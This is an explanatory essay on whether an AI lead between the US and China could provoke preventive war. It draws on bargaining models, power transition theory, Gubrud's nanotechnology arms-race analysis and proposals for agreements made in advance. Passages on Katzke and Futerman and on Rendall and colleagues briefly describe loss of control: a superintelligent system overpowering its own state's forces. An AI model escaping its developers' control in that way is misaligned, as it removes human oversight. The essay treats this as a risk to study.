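# When one country or bloc leads in a transformative technology: the danger to peace and the case for agreeing rules beforehand

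## How a technological lead can change the balance of power

A country that moves well ahead of its rivals in a technology with uses across the whole economy may be able to make demands of them that it could not make before. Britain held such a lead in steam power in the nineteenth century. The current discussion is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI) and about the United States and China. The main question is whether a lead, or merely the expectation of one, could cause an arms race or a war. If it could, governments might reduce the danger by agreeing how to develop, share and limit the technology before anyone knows who will be ahead. There is disagreement about whether this would work and whether another approach would be safer.

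Some political leaders already speak as if everything depended on who leads in AI. Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite this line as an example of an American belief that a race is under way. They think the race itself is dangerous, and argue that a government that fears a disarming first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis, even if its fear is unfounded.

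### What a lead consists of

Economists call inventions such as steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who brought the term into use in the 1990s, defined these technologies by three features: they spread to most sectors of the economy, keep improving, and make further inventions easier. Many economists now put AI in this class.

A lead in a general-purpose technology has much broader effects than a lead in a single weapon. It raises output, and with it the revenue a state can spend on its forces. It also improves many weapons at once and speeds up the search for the next ones. A quieter submarine changes war at sea, but it does nothing for steelmaking or medicine, and the government that owns it can scrap it without making its citizens poorer. Rivals also find a general-purpose lead hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point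 out that analysts can count planes and missiles, but AI is harder to count, and the tests that researchers use to gauge its abilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about which of them is stronger.

A lead here means the gap, in time or capability, between the most advanced state or bloc and its nearest rival. If the technology is improving fast, a lead of only six months can mean a large difference in what each side can do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a small head start in AI might also compound into a much larger one. The usual reason for expecting this is that AI systems can help build their successors, so whoever has the better systems also improves faster.

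A technological lead could threaten peace by upsetting the balance of power, a distribution of strength in which no state can impose its will on the other major states. A modest lead might only tilt the balance, while an extreme one could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest define this as the ability of a state to secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI can provide such an advantage. The leader would have to reduce the harm it expected from a nuclear-armed rival's retaliation to an acceptable level, which would take several demanding technical feats at once. But they also think that the mere possibility could frighten foreign governments into extreme measures. A lead could therefore cause a war because rivals believed it would be decisive, even if it would not be.

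### Why states fight when fighting costs both of them

The standard explanation of why a fear of falling behind would lead to war instead of negotiation starts from a puzzle that *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) put at the centre of the study of war. Because fighting is destructive, both governments would have been better off agreeing to whatever division of territory or influence the war produces, without fighting. The puzzle remains even if one side expected to gain from the war, because it could have gained more from a deal, so an explanation has to identify what prevented the deal.

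Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 1, the winner of a war takes all of it, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Each then expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, so both would do better with any split between 40/60 and 60/40. This interval is called the bargaining range. If one state would instead win nine times in ten, it will insist on at least 0.8, and the other, which expects nothing from a war, will settle for very little. The range has moved, but it is as wide as before. So a lead that both sides recognise, and that isn't changing, gives the weaker state a worse deal but gives neither state a reason to fight.

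Fearon finds two ways in which rational governments can still end up at war. In one, each side knows more about its own forces and resolve than the other does, and has an incentive to exaggerate both to get better terms. A government can't prove that it is stronger than it looks by saying so, because a weak government would say the same thing. A technology that is hard to count makes this problem worse.

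The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have both reason and power to break it. Courts can enforce contracts within a country, but no such authority exists above states. Fearon cautions that the lack of an enforcer does not explain war by itself, since it is constant and most states are at peace most of the time. It matters only in particular situations, two of which people often confuse.

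In a pre-emptive war, a state attacks because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent and that striking first brings an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. In the example above, suppose each state's chance of winning rises to 0.65 if it attacks first and falls to 0.35 if it is attacked first. Attacking first is now worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to either state, and no division of 1 can give both sides 0.55. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not reason that someone would attack whatever the diplomats agreed.

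A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. It need not believe that its rival will ever invade. Fearon argues that the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. The example given is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody thought Iraq would go on to invade the United States, but control of much of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on that oil.

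Preventive war is the more relevant of the two for a technology that takes years to develop, though writers do not always use the terms consistently. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's causes to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It puts most weight on the commitment problem but calls the resulting war "pre-emptive". That war would be preventive in the sense used here, because it would come in the lead-up to one state getting the technology.

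### A war that both sides can see coming

Suppose now that the two equal states have to divide a good worth 1 every year for four years. If they go to war, each side takes a one-time loss of 0.1, and the winner keeps the whole good from then on. Both know that one of them is about to make a technical advance that will lower the other's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.1, starting in the second year.

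If the declining state attacks at once, it can expect 4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.9.

If the declining state waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole good in the first year, worth 1. After that, the declining state could get only 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2 by fighting for the remaining three years, so the rising state need concede no more than 0.2 to keep it from attacking. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, and war now is worth 1.9, so it attacks. The war also gives the rising state only 1.9, while an even split in all four years would give each side 2.0, if something could bind them both to it.

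Neither government in this example is mistaken, bluffing or especially aggressive. The rising state would gladly promise an even split to avoid being attacked while it is still vulnerable, but the promise is worthless because both sides know it will be able to insist on more in the second year. A more generous rising state would not change the result much. It could secure 3 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 2.6 of the remaining 3 by fighting in the second year, so it can't credibly promise to give away more than 0.4. Waiting would then be worth 1.4 to the other state, still well short of 1.9.

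Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this reasoning into a general condition. The size of the power shift is what the rising state could secure by fighting next period minus what it could secure by fighting now. If the shift exceeds what the two sides together save by not fighting, no promise that the rising state can be trusted to keep will be enough to prevent war. In the example, the rising state's figure goes from 1.9 to 2.6, a shift of 0.7, while peace saves only 0.2. Powell shows that the condition also covers the gunslingers, since a state that passes up the first shot gives its opponent a sudden increase in strength.

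What does the damage is a shift that is both large and fast. Let the declining state end up just as weak, with a 0.1 chance of winning, but get there by steps:

| Year | Chance of winning, sudden fall | Chance of winning, gradual fall | Share that buys peace in the gradual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The payments in the last column add up to 1.9, which is what the declining state could get by attacking at the start. In each later year, the remaining payments equal what it could get by attacking then. Slightly larger payments would make peace the better choice in every year. The rising state keeps 2.1, more than it would get from a war. The same eventual loss of power can therefore happen peacefully if it is slow enough for the two sides to keep adjusting their bargain. So it matters a great deal whether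 a lead in AI would open over decades or within a year or two, as people who expect AI to speed up its own development think possible.

Doubt about the future also weakens the case for attacking. Suppose the declining state is unsure whether its rival's project will work, and that failure would leave the two equal. With the numbers above, and the same generous payment in the first year, attacking is worthwhile only if the declining state thinks the project has more than about a 42 per cent chance of working. Real governments would be unsure about much more than that. Patell and Guest list three such doubts: whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, whether the United States is on course for one, and whether it would want to use it to threaten another country's survival. Each makes a rival somewhat less likely to attack, but they can fade quickly if progress becomes visible.

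Powell developed the argument that war can happen without hidden information partly because explanations based on hidden information fit some wars badly. During the 1930s British ministers were unsure what Hitler wanted, and they made one concession after another in the hope of satisfying him. By the summer of 1939 they were much surer, and Britain went to war after concluding that it would rather fight his government than accommodate it.

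Fearon also considers disputes over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Advanced computer chips and access to the best AI models are somewhat similar, because a state that gives them up in one bargain is in a weaker position in the next. Fearon later showed that such disputes need not lead to war as long as the states can make concessions small enough that none abruptly changes the military odds. A concession that carried one side past some threshold of capability would be much harder to agree on.

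Powell adds another route to war, which doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money for as long as the rivalry lasts, and a government may decide that one war would be cheaper, so an arms race can be dangerous even if nobody wins it. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in 1953 that he worried the expense of staying permanently ahead of the Soviet Union might itself "drive us to war".

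All these models show how rational governments could end up at war, but how often this happens is a question for the historical record. Fearon expects preventive motives to lead to war mostly in combination with other causes. In the model, a rising state that could reliably hand over or limit some of its new strength would have good reason to do so, since this would avert an attack. Whether any state could do this with a technology like AI is among the hardest questions in the debate.

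### Power transition theory and the count of sixteen cases

An older line of work, power transition theory, approaches the danger through history. A. F. K. Organski, in *World Politics* (1958), argued that the international system is most stable when one state is clearly dominant, and that major war becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with it. Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), traced the great wars to states growing at different rates while the rules and privileges of the existing order still reflect an earlier distribution of strength. In the past, a war between the leading powers has usually ended that mismatch.

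Organski's version contradicts the older belief that an even balance keeps the peace. The same disagreement appears in the dispute over AI, where anyone who thinks parity is dangerous has a reason to want one side firmly ahead. Organski also expected the challenger to start the war, whereas in Fearon's model the declining state starts it.

The best-known version today is the "Thucydides Trap" described by Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. He named it after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. De Guzman (2026), in *Xi Warns Trump of ‘Thucydides’ Trap’*, reported that Xi Jinping wondered aloud to Trump in May 2026 whether their countries could overcome a drift toward war. On a visit to Washington that September, Xi said the trap "can be overcome". Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides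 Trap*, thought this was possibly the most consequential sentence of the trip.

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Twelve ended in war. One of the four that didn't was the rivalry between Portugal and Spain after Columbus's first voyage. The two crowns settled it in 1494 with the Treaty of Tordesillas, which drew a line on the map to divide the lands that either might discover. They had something close to an enforcer in the pope, who could threaten both monarchs with excommunication. The Belfer Center's account stresses this threat and the fact that neither country could afford another war.

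Twelve wars in sixteen cases do not establish a 75 per cent chance of war between the United States and China, though readers often interpret the figure that way. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, criticises the project's unclear definitions, neglect of other causes of war, and selection of cases. Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, makes similar complaints about selection and measurement. Students and faculty at New York University who tried to replicate the project found that it never formally defined "rising" and "ruling" power, and that it relied on a single reference work, *The New Cambridge Modern History*, to settle disagreements among historians.

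The cases show this looseness. In the first half of the sixteenth century, the Hapsburgs appear as the rising power against France and the ruling power against the Ottomans. The two rivalries were also connected, since the French king sought an alliance with the sultan against the Hapsburg emperor. The file also mixes quite different kinds of war. France, the ruling power, moved first against the Hapsburgs because it feared their growth, which looks like preventive war. Sweden, a rising power, invaded Germany in 1630, during a religious war that had begun without it.

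Even if Allison's sixteen cases were a fair and independent sample, twelve wars would be consistent with a true rate of war anywhere between about 48 and 93 per cent. Hanania reports in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison concedes the set is too small for statistical claims. The set also has no comparison group. To learn whether power shifts raise the risk of war, researchers would need to know how often major rivals fought when power was not shifting.

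The same cases support other explanations about as well. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap* sorts them by whether the rivals had alliances. Nine of the ten cases with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. This contrast is larger than any in Allison's own tally, but it comes from the same small and disputed set of cases. Ma and Kang, in *Beyond Power Transitions*, object that the theory rests entirely on European examples, and they examine 1,500 years of East Asian history. The end of the Cold War is a recent counter-example. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a relatively peaceful change in the distribution of power among the great powers.

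Another difficulty is that Allison's sixteen cases are about a weaker state catching up with a stronger one. A lead in AI could instead carry the strongest state further ahead of everyone else, and the challenger would then be the frightened party. Allison's cases offer very little evidence about that situation, but Fearon's and Powell's reasoning still applies because it depends only on who expects to lose ground and how quickly.

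### Four positions

Views on what to do about such a lead fall roughly into four camps. The first holds that a lead would endanger peace whoever had it, so states should agree on transition rules (terms on how they will develop, share, limit and check the technology while power is shifting) before anyone knows who will be ahead. The second wants one country or coalition to take the lead and set the terms for the rest, because it thinks a race between equals, or a victory by the wrong side, would be worse. The third wants rivals to hold each other in check, either by threatening any project that looks like a bid for dominance or by becoming resilient enough that a rival's lead could not be used against them. The fourth argues that no lead will be decisive, because technology spreads, putting it to use takes time, and nuclear deterrence will survive.

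## The view that a lead would endanger peace

Writers made this argument about a different technology long before they applied it to AI. In the conference paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, discussed molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building things atom by atom with tiny machines that could also copy themselves. American military planners were then describing a future in which the United States stayed ahead of every rival indefinitely. Gubrud replied that people who imagine future weapons tend to assume that only their own side will have them. He thought that several hostile states with molecular manufacturing could not keep an armed peace for long.

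The paper contains one of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Gubrud meant AI that at least rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in nearly any industrial or military task. He thought AGI could create most of the same dangers by itself, because the need for people limits the size of industries and armies.

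### From faster production to war

Gubrud supposed that a mature machine might copy itself in about fifteen minutes. A state could then multiply its machines until it ran short of materials or energy, perhaps within hours, and have its finished weapons within about a day. Early versions would be slower and need special facilities.

Growth of this kind puts great pressure on governments to start rearming first. If capacity doubles every T minutes and one side starts d minutes late, that side trails by a factor of 2^(d/T) for as long as both are growing. With a fifteen-minute doubling time, an hour's delay leaves it behind by 16 to 1. Gubrud thought an advantage of a few to one might ensure the success of a surprise attack. The late starter would catch up once both sides had run out of materials, but it would have to survive until then. A government that merely suspected its rival had begun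 would therefore have reason to begin too, and a state with slightly worse technology might begin early and in secret.

Nuclear weapons might not restrain such a race. Gubrud imagined deep shelters for whole populations, huge numbers of cheap interceptors, and insect-sized devices that could slip into a country and disable its missiles. He also noted that a threatened state could respond by using the new machines to build far more warheads, perhaps millions. So he thought nuclear deterrence might last for some time, in a more frightening form.

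Governments would also find it much harder to know how strong their rivals were. Gubrud expected arsenals to be secret, untested and partly "virtual". A count of a state's current weapons is a poor measure of its strength if it could build a hundred times as many by next week.

Warning times would also shrink. The two sides' machines would mingle at sea and in orbit, and as their numbers grew, each would be closer to its nearest enemy. An attacker could strike everywhere at once, before the victim's machines could warn one another. Gubrud compared this with the period between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Long-range missiles arrived near the end of that period and cut warning to minutes, while American forces were still planning to strike first if a major war looked inevitable. The rivalry became less dangerous after both governments accepted that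 neither could win a nuclear war. He expected the new technology to follow a similar course and to be most dangerous while it was emerging.

Finally, states that can make what they need from local materials have less reason to trade, and so less to lose by fighting. Gubrud thought this would happen just as the new machines made the oceans, Antarctica and space worth competing for. The point about trade is probably the weakest part of the argument, since Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before 1914 and still went to war. The argument does not depend much on it, though, because most of the danger comes from the rate of growth, which could give two governments with no serious quarrel a reason to fear each other.

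### Rough equals or a single leader

Gubrud didn't expect any country to get far ahead. Research was already spread across the world, and getting the technology sooner would cost so much more that even a huge national effort would gain a lead of a few years at most. The leading country would then have to decide whether to use its advantage to prevent a competitor from arising. Gubrud doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, or that leaders of a democracy would start a war even against a disarmed power that had not provoked them. He expected several states to acquire the technology at about the same time, and he thought the worst danger was a confrontation between rough equals.

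Gubrud's paper gives only limited support to the claim that a single leader would endanger peace. He observed that a country completely at the mercy of a stronger one may seek an accommodation, while threats between equals usually make both more hostile. By that reasoning, a very large lead could be safer than a small one. He thought a decisive advantage implausible, but he expected the fear of one to drive an arms race, and called rivals' determination to rule it out "ultimately the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race".

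Still, equality between such states would be very fragile. If two countries had identical machines and one started an hour before the other, it would lead by 16 to 1. Both would always be close to the kind of sudden, large shift in power that can lead to preventive war. Gubrud's rough equals would therefore have much the same problem as a leader and a follower, but on a much shorter timescale.

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, of the think tank the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought a real lead was more likely. In a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), they replied to Gubrud that even a few months' advantage could be decisive if the leader had prepared its designs in advance. If every state would attack any rival that fell behind it, the first state to get the technology would know it was first because nobody had attacked it. It would then have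 a strong incentive to strike while it was still sure it was first. Phoenix and Treder thought the outcome might be a catastrophic war or a world dictatorship.

Phoenix and Treder also thought that a small starter factory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum, which weakens this reasoning. If they were right, a state that nobody had attacked couldn't be sure it was the only one with a factory, and a strike might miss some factories. They wanted others to scrutinise the argument carefully, because if it was wrong and people believed it, it could lead to needless and destructive attacks.

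### The call for rules before the technology arrived

By the early 2000s the worry had reached American defence circles. In *Small Security*, published by the National Defense University in March 2002, Petersen and Egan quoted Gubrud at length on the end of deterrence. They also quoted Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought molecular manufacturing had more potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power. Jeremiah worried that a badly informed policymaker might respond with restrictions that held back useful commercial work, while anyone outside the rules gained an irreversible advantage.

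In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) argued that the threat of mutual destruction and countries' dependence on trade with each other had prevented a third world war. He argued that molecular manufacturing would weaken both, so governments needed to find replacements in advance. He thought it impractical to give up the technology and reckless to wait and see. Treder wrote that his think tank also aimed to stop any single country, bloc or company from gaining a monopoly.

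The most detailed proposal came from Vandermolen (2006), a US Navy intelligence officer, in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*. He rejected leaving development to the market because he expected several programmes to succeed and an arms race to follow. He also rejected a ban, because inspectors would have no exotic materials to look for and poor countries would have much to gain by cheating. He favoured a plan from Treder's think tank to develop a sealed "nanofactory" that could make only approved products and to distribute copies around the world, so that fewer governments would want programmes of their own. An international body would run the scheme. Vandermolen opposed sole American control because a purely American programme might fall behind and because American dominance of the field would cause great resentment.

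Vandermolen wanted work on the rules to start at once, because setting up the international body would take many years of diplomacy and the technology might be ten years away or fifty. He also thought that whoever was ahead would be less likely to accept regulation, particularly if it would reduce or eliminate their lead. This claim is also central to the case for early rules about AI. But although his plan was meant to avoid a race, it required the international body to run a closely guarded crash programme and finish before anyone else.

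Nobody has developed molecular manufacturing of this kind, so the reasoning about arms races remains untested. In 2008, Phoenix and Treder thought it technically plausible before 2020 if a large programme began around 2010. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, wrote that it did not exist and might not be feasible. The episode shows how wrong informed people can be about when a technology will arrive, and a government that trusted such a forecast could have gone to war in 2010 to stop a rival from building a nanofactory, which still doesn't exist.

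### The argument applied to AI

Gubrud's remarks about AI have held up better than his remarks about molecular machines, but he thought automated factories using ordinary methods would reproduce themselves much more slowly than those machines. If capacity took a year to double, a state that started six months late would face a rival with only 1.4 times its capacity, and a delay of an hour would make no difference. Governments would have time to talk before a large gap opened. People who apply the argument to AI therefore worry less about factories than about AI that helps to design better AI, which might improve much faster.

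Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, direct their version of the argument at Americans who want a national project to reach superintelligence first. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that anyone who believes these things should expect a race to end badly.

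The first danger is war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. (Katzke and Futerman call this a preemptive attack, but it would be preventive as the terms are used here.) They see only three ways for the racing state to avoid the danger:

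- The rival may not understand what is at stake. But in that case it isn't racing, and there is no need to race against it.
- The racing state may hide its progress. But data centres, electricity use and supply chains are hard to conceal.
- The rival may think it can still win. But then the race must be so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Espionage doesn't solve the problem, because the lead disappears if rivals can steal the work, and they have more reason to attack if they can't. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states falling behind regularly turned to force. This is weak evidence, since players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war.

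Katzke and Futerman's second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the state that owns it. A state would probably gain such a large advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave the least time to work out how to control it. The third danger is concentration of power at home. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. A project run quickly and in secret would also escape most democratic checks, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race.

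Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race if it doesn't. This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race whatever the other did. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their table gives 2 to the state that holds back and 0 to the one that races. These two numbers must be the wrong way round, because as printed they make holding back the better choice in every case. With the numbers swapped, holding back is the better choice for any state that thinks the chance of the other doing the same is more than one in nine.

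That would make agreement fairly easy, but the result depends on treating defeat as only slightly worse than a race. Katzke and Futerman say elsewhere that a state would regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If defeat scores −100 instead of 0, a state needs to be about 93 per cent confident in the other's restraint. If its leaders also think a race would be nearly as bad as defeat, at −90, the figure falls to about 56 per cent. The prospects for restraint therefore depend heavily on whether governments believe a race is likely to end in war or loss of control, and on how well they can check on each other.

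Rendall and colleagues described a similar "triple risk" in October 2026. A state that races may be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. The risk of being overtaken is obvious but easy to neglect. At most one side can win, and a government that starts a race can't be sure it will win.

They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Clear signs that the other side's AI was improving at a runaway pace could make an attack more likely. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Taiwan adds to the danger because its status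 is already disputed and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a new risk, and potentially the worst. They argue that AGI is quicker and easier to develop without regard for safety, so a race rewards those who neglect safety. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

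They also doubt that the United States and China are racing at all. China, at least in public, does not obviously talk or act as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. But they fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

### Separating the harms

The dangers in these accounts have three different causes. The first is a real lead, which its owner could use to coerce or disarm other states, for example, or to let a few people take power at home. The lead has to be large, and much depends on who holds it. The second is fear of a lead, because rivals may do harm in trying to prevent one, whether or not it would have been decisive. The third is haste in a race. Two countries could stay level throughout, with no intention of attacking each other, and still lose control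 of AI because neither took the time to make it safe.

Reducing one of these dangers can make another worse. A wide gap gives the leader time for safety work but gives the rival more reason to attack. If the gap is narrow, the rival has less reason to attack because it still has some hope of winning, but both sides are under pressure to cut corners on safety. Secrecy can protect a lead from theft, but it leaves other governments to guess how large the lead is.

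### Whether a clear lead could calm rivals

According to hegemonic stability theory, a dominant state can keep the peace because resisting it is pointless and it has an interest in maintaining order. The theory began in economics. Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so severe partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to.

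Wohlforth made a similar case about security in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* in 1999. He argued that American dominance after the Cold War was both durable and peaceful, when most scholars thought it was unstable and would not last. As Nuno Monteiro sums up the argument in *Unrest Assured*, no other state would be able to challenge the United States for decades, so none would compete with it for dominance. The United States would also have good reason to manage security in the rest of the world.

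The claim that any lead is dangerous faces a serious objection. In the bargaining model, a settled lead gives neither side a reason to fight. Gubrud also remarks that very weak states may seek an accommodation, and no other major power has gone to war with the United States since the Soviet Union collapsed.

In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro disputes the idea that a world with one dominant power is peaceful. He accepts that American military dominance has significant benefits but expects it to involve the United States in frequent wars. Since 1991 the country has fought several much weaker opponents, including Serbia, the Taliban and, twice, Iraq. Phoenix and Treder had a similar doubt about molecular manufacturing. They allowed that a lasting imbalance might prevent small wars from growing into large ones, but noted that even powerful governments find it hard to stop local conflicts.

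American dominance after 1991 also differed from the lead people fear in AI. It came about because the Soviet Union collapsed, so no rival had to decide whether to stop an American project as it neared completion. Russia and China kept their nuclear weapons, so accepting American dominance did not put their survival at risk. Wohlforth expected that dominance to last for decades. A lead in AI might last only months, in which case rivals would have reason to hold out, and the leader would have reason to use its advantage before it disappeared. Phoenix and Treder thought a state that believed it was clearly ahead might try to secure its position by force, and could cause the war it hoped to avoid.

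Hegemonic stability theory therefore gives fairly good reason to think that states can live with a large, settled and lasting lead, provided it doesn't threaten their survival. But it doesn't explain how a country could gain such a lead in AI without first passing through a period when its rivals can see the lead coming and still have time to resist.

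## The case for agreeing the rules before anyone leads

Rivals have the most to offer each other before either takes the lead, although that period is also dangerous. Neither knows which of them will lead, so each has reason to want a promise that the winner will leave the loser reasonably well off. Once one is clearly ahead, only the one behind still wants that promise.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, put forward an early version of this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. A company could start by promising to share any profit above, say, a trillion dollars a year with the whole world. The promise would cost almost nothing at the time, because any given company is extremely unlikely to earn that much. A company already earning that much would be much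 harder to persuade.

Bostrom appealed largely to ethics, but Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that self-interest could be enough. Its author, Fin Moorhouse, is a researcher at Forethought, which studies how advanced AI could change the world. Moorhouse compares an early agreement between great powers to mutual insurance. Two neighbours can agree to share the cost of a fire while both houses are standing, but once one has burned down, the owner of the other has no reason to join.

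### The value of a gamble for everything

In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and AI is about to make far more available. Whichever country gains a decisive strategic advantage will control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Each government thinks it has an even chance of winning.

If a government cared only about the average result, it would value this gamble at about 5,000 units. Moorhouse assumes instead that governments care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Utility (how much a government values an outcome) is then the logarithm of its resources. With logarithms to base 10, winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0. The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, which is also the utility of 100 units. Each government would therefore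 value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, much less than the 5,000 it would get from an even split.

A government with probability p of winning values the gamble at 10^(4p) units. The table shows what happens as one side becomes the favourite. The last column gives the joint gain from a deal, which is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to make up for not racing.

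| Favourite's chance of winning | Value of the race to the favourite | Value of the race to the other side | Joint gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

A side accepts an even split until its chance of winning reaches about 92.5 per cent. At 90 per cent it values the race at 3,981 units and accepts, while at 95 per cent it values the race at 6,310 units and refuses. The two sides can still reach an agreement beyond that point, but the weaker one has to settle for less than half. At 99 per cent the stronger side insists on at least 91 per cent of the total. The weaker side could still get up to about 880 units, compared with the 1.1 units that its chance in the race is worth.

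### Why waiting makes a deal less valuable

The joint gain is largest at even odds, and Moorhouse shows that both sides should expect it to shrink as they learn more. Suppose the odds are even today and a test next year will make one side a 90 per cent favourite, but nobody knows which side. The joint gain is 9,800 units today and 6,016 next year, whichever side the test favours.

The same thing happens when one side is already ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance, and news next year is equally likely to raise it to 95 per cent or lower it to 65 per cent. The average has to stay at 80, because if both governments expected the news to favour China, they would already have lowered their estimate. The joint gain is 8,409 units today. Next year it will be either 3,689 or 9,577, an average of 6,633. Good news for China adds much less than bad news takes away, because the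 joint gain hardly changes near even odds and falls steeply towards the extremes.

Suppose the two sides always divide the joint gain equally, on top of what the race is worth to each. The United States, as the favourite, would then rather wait for the news, while China would rather sign today. Signing today gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait, the United States will get either 8,154 or 5,186, a gamble that it values as highly as a certain 6,503. China will get either 1,846 or 4,814, a gamble that it values at 2,981. But both would prefer a split of 6,700 to 3,300 today to waiting. A country that is behind can therefore give the favourite part of its share in return for signing early and still do better than if it waited.

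The example favours racing because it assumes that the race itself destroys nothing. In the bargaining model of war, a deal was worth having because it avoided the losses from fighting. In Moorhouse's model, the whole benefit of a deal comes from removing risk. A real race could involve both losses and risk. Suppose the race has a one in ten chance of causing a war or a loss of control that leaves each country with 1 unit. A government that thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of winning if nothing goes wrong then has an 85.5 per cent chance overall. The race is worth only 2,630 units to it, so it accepts the even split that it would otherwise refuse.

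### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends heavily on governments disliking risk. If twice the resources were always twice as good, the race at even odds would be worth about 5,000 units to each side, and neither would gain from a deal. In a smaller example, Moorhouse assumes a milder aversion to risk, measuring utility by the square root of resources. With that measure applied to the larger numbers, a side refuses an even split once its chance of winning passes about 70 per cent.

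Nobody knows which measure best describes a real government. Most leaders would presumably rather be secure than toss a coin for the world. But Moorhouse notes that people with impartial moral goals may value resources in closer proportion to the amount. A government convinced that its own system is best for everyone might think this way, and it would object much less to the coin toss.

The favourite's willingness to accept an even split also depends on how much the loser would keep. With logarithmic utility, falling to 1 unit is terrible and falling to zero would be infinitely bad. If the loser could keep the 10 units it has now, the favourite would start refusing an even split at about a 90 per cent chance of winning. If the loser could keep 100, that threshold would drop to about 85 per cent. So a country that expects its nuclear weapons to keep it independent even if it loses has less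 need of insurance.

The two governments in the example also agree on the odds, though they don't have to agree exactly. If each believed it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, each would still prefer an even split to the race. If each believed it had a 95 per cent chance, together they would demand more than 12,600 of the 10,000 units available. As Fearon pointed out, governments also have reason to exaggerate their strength.

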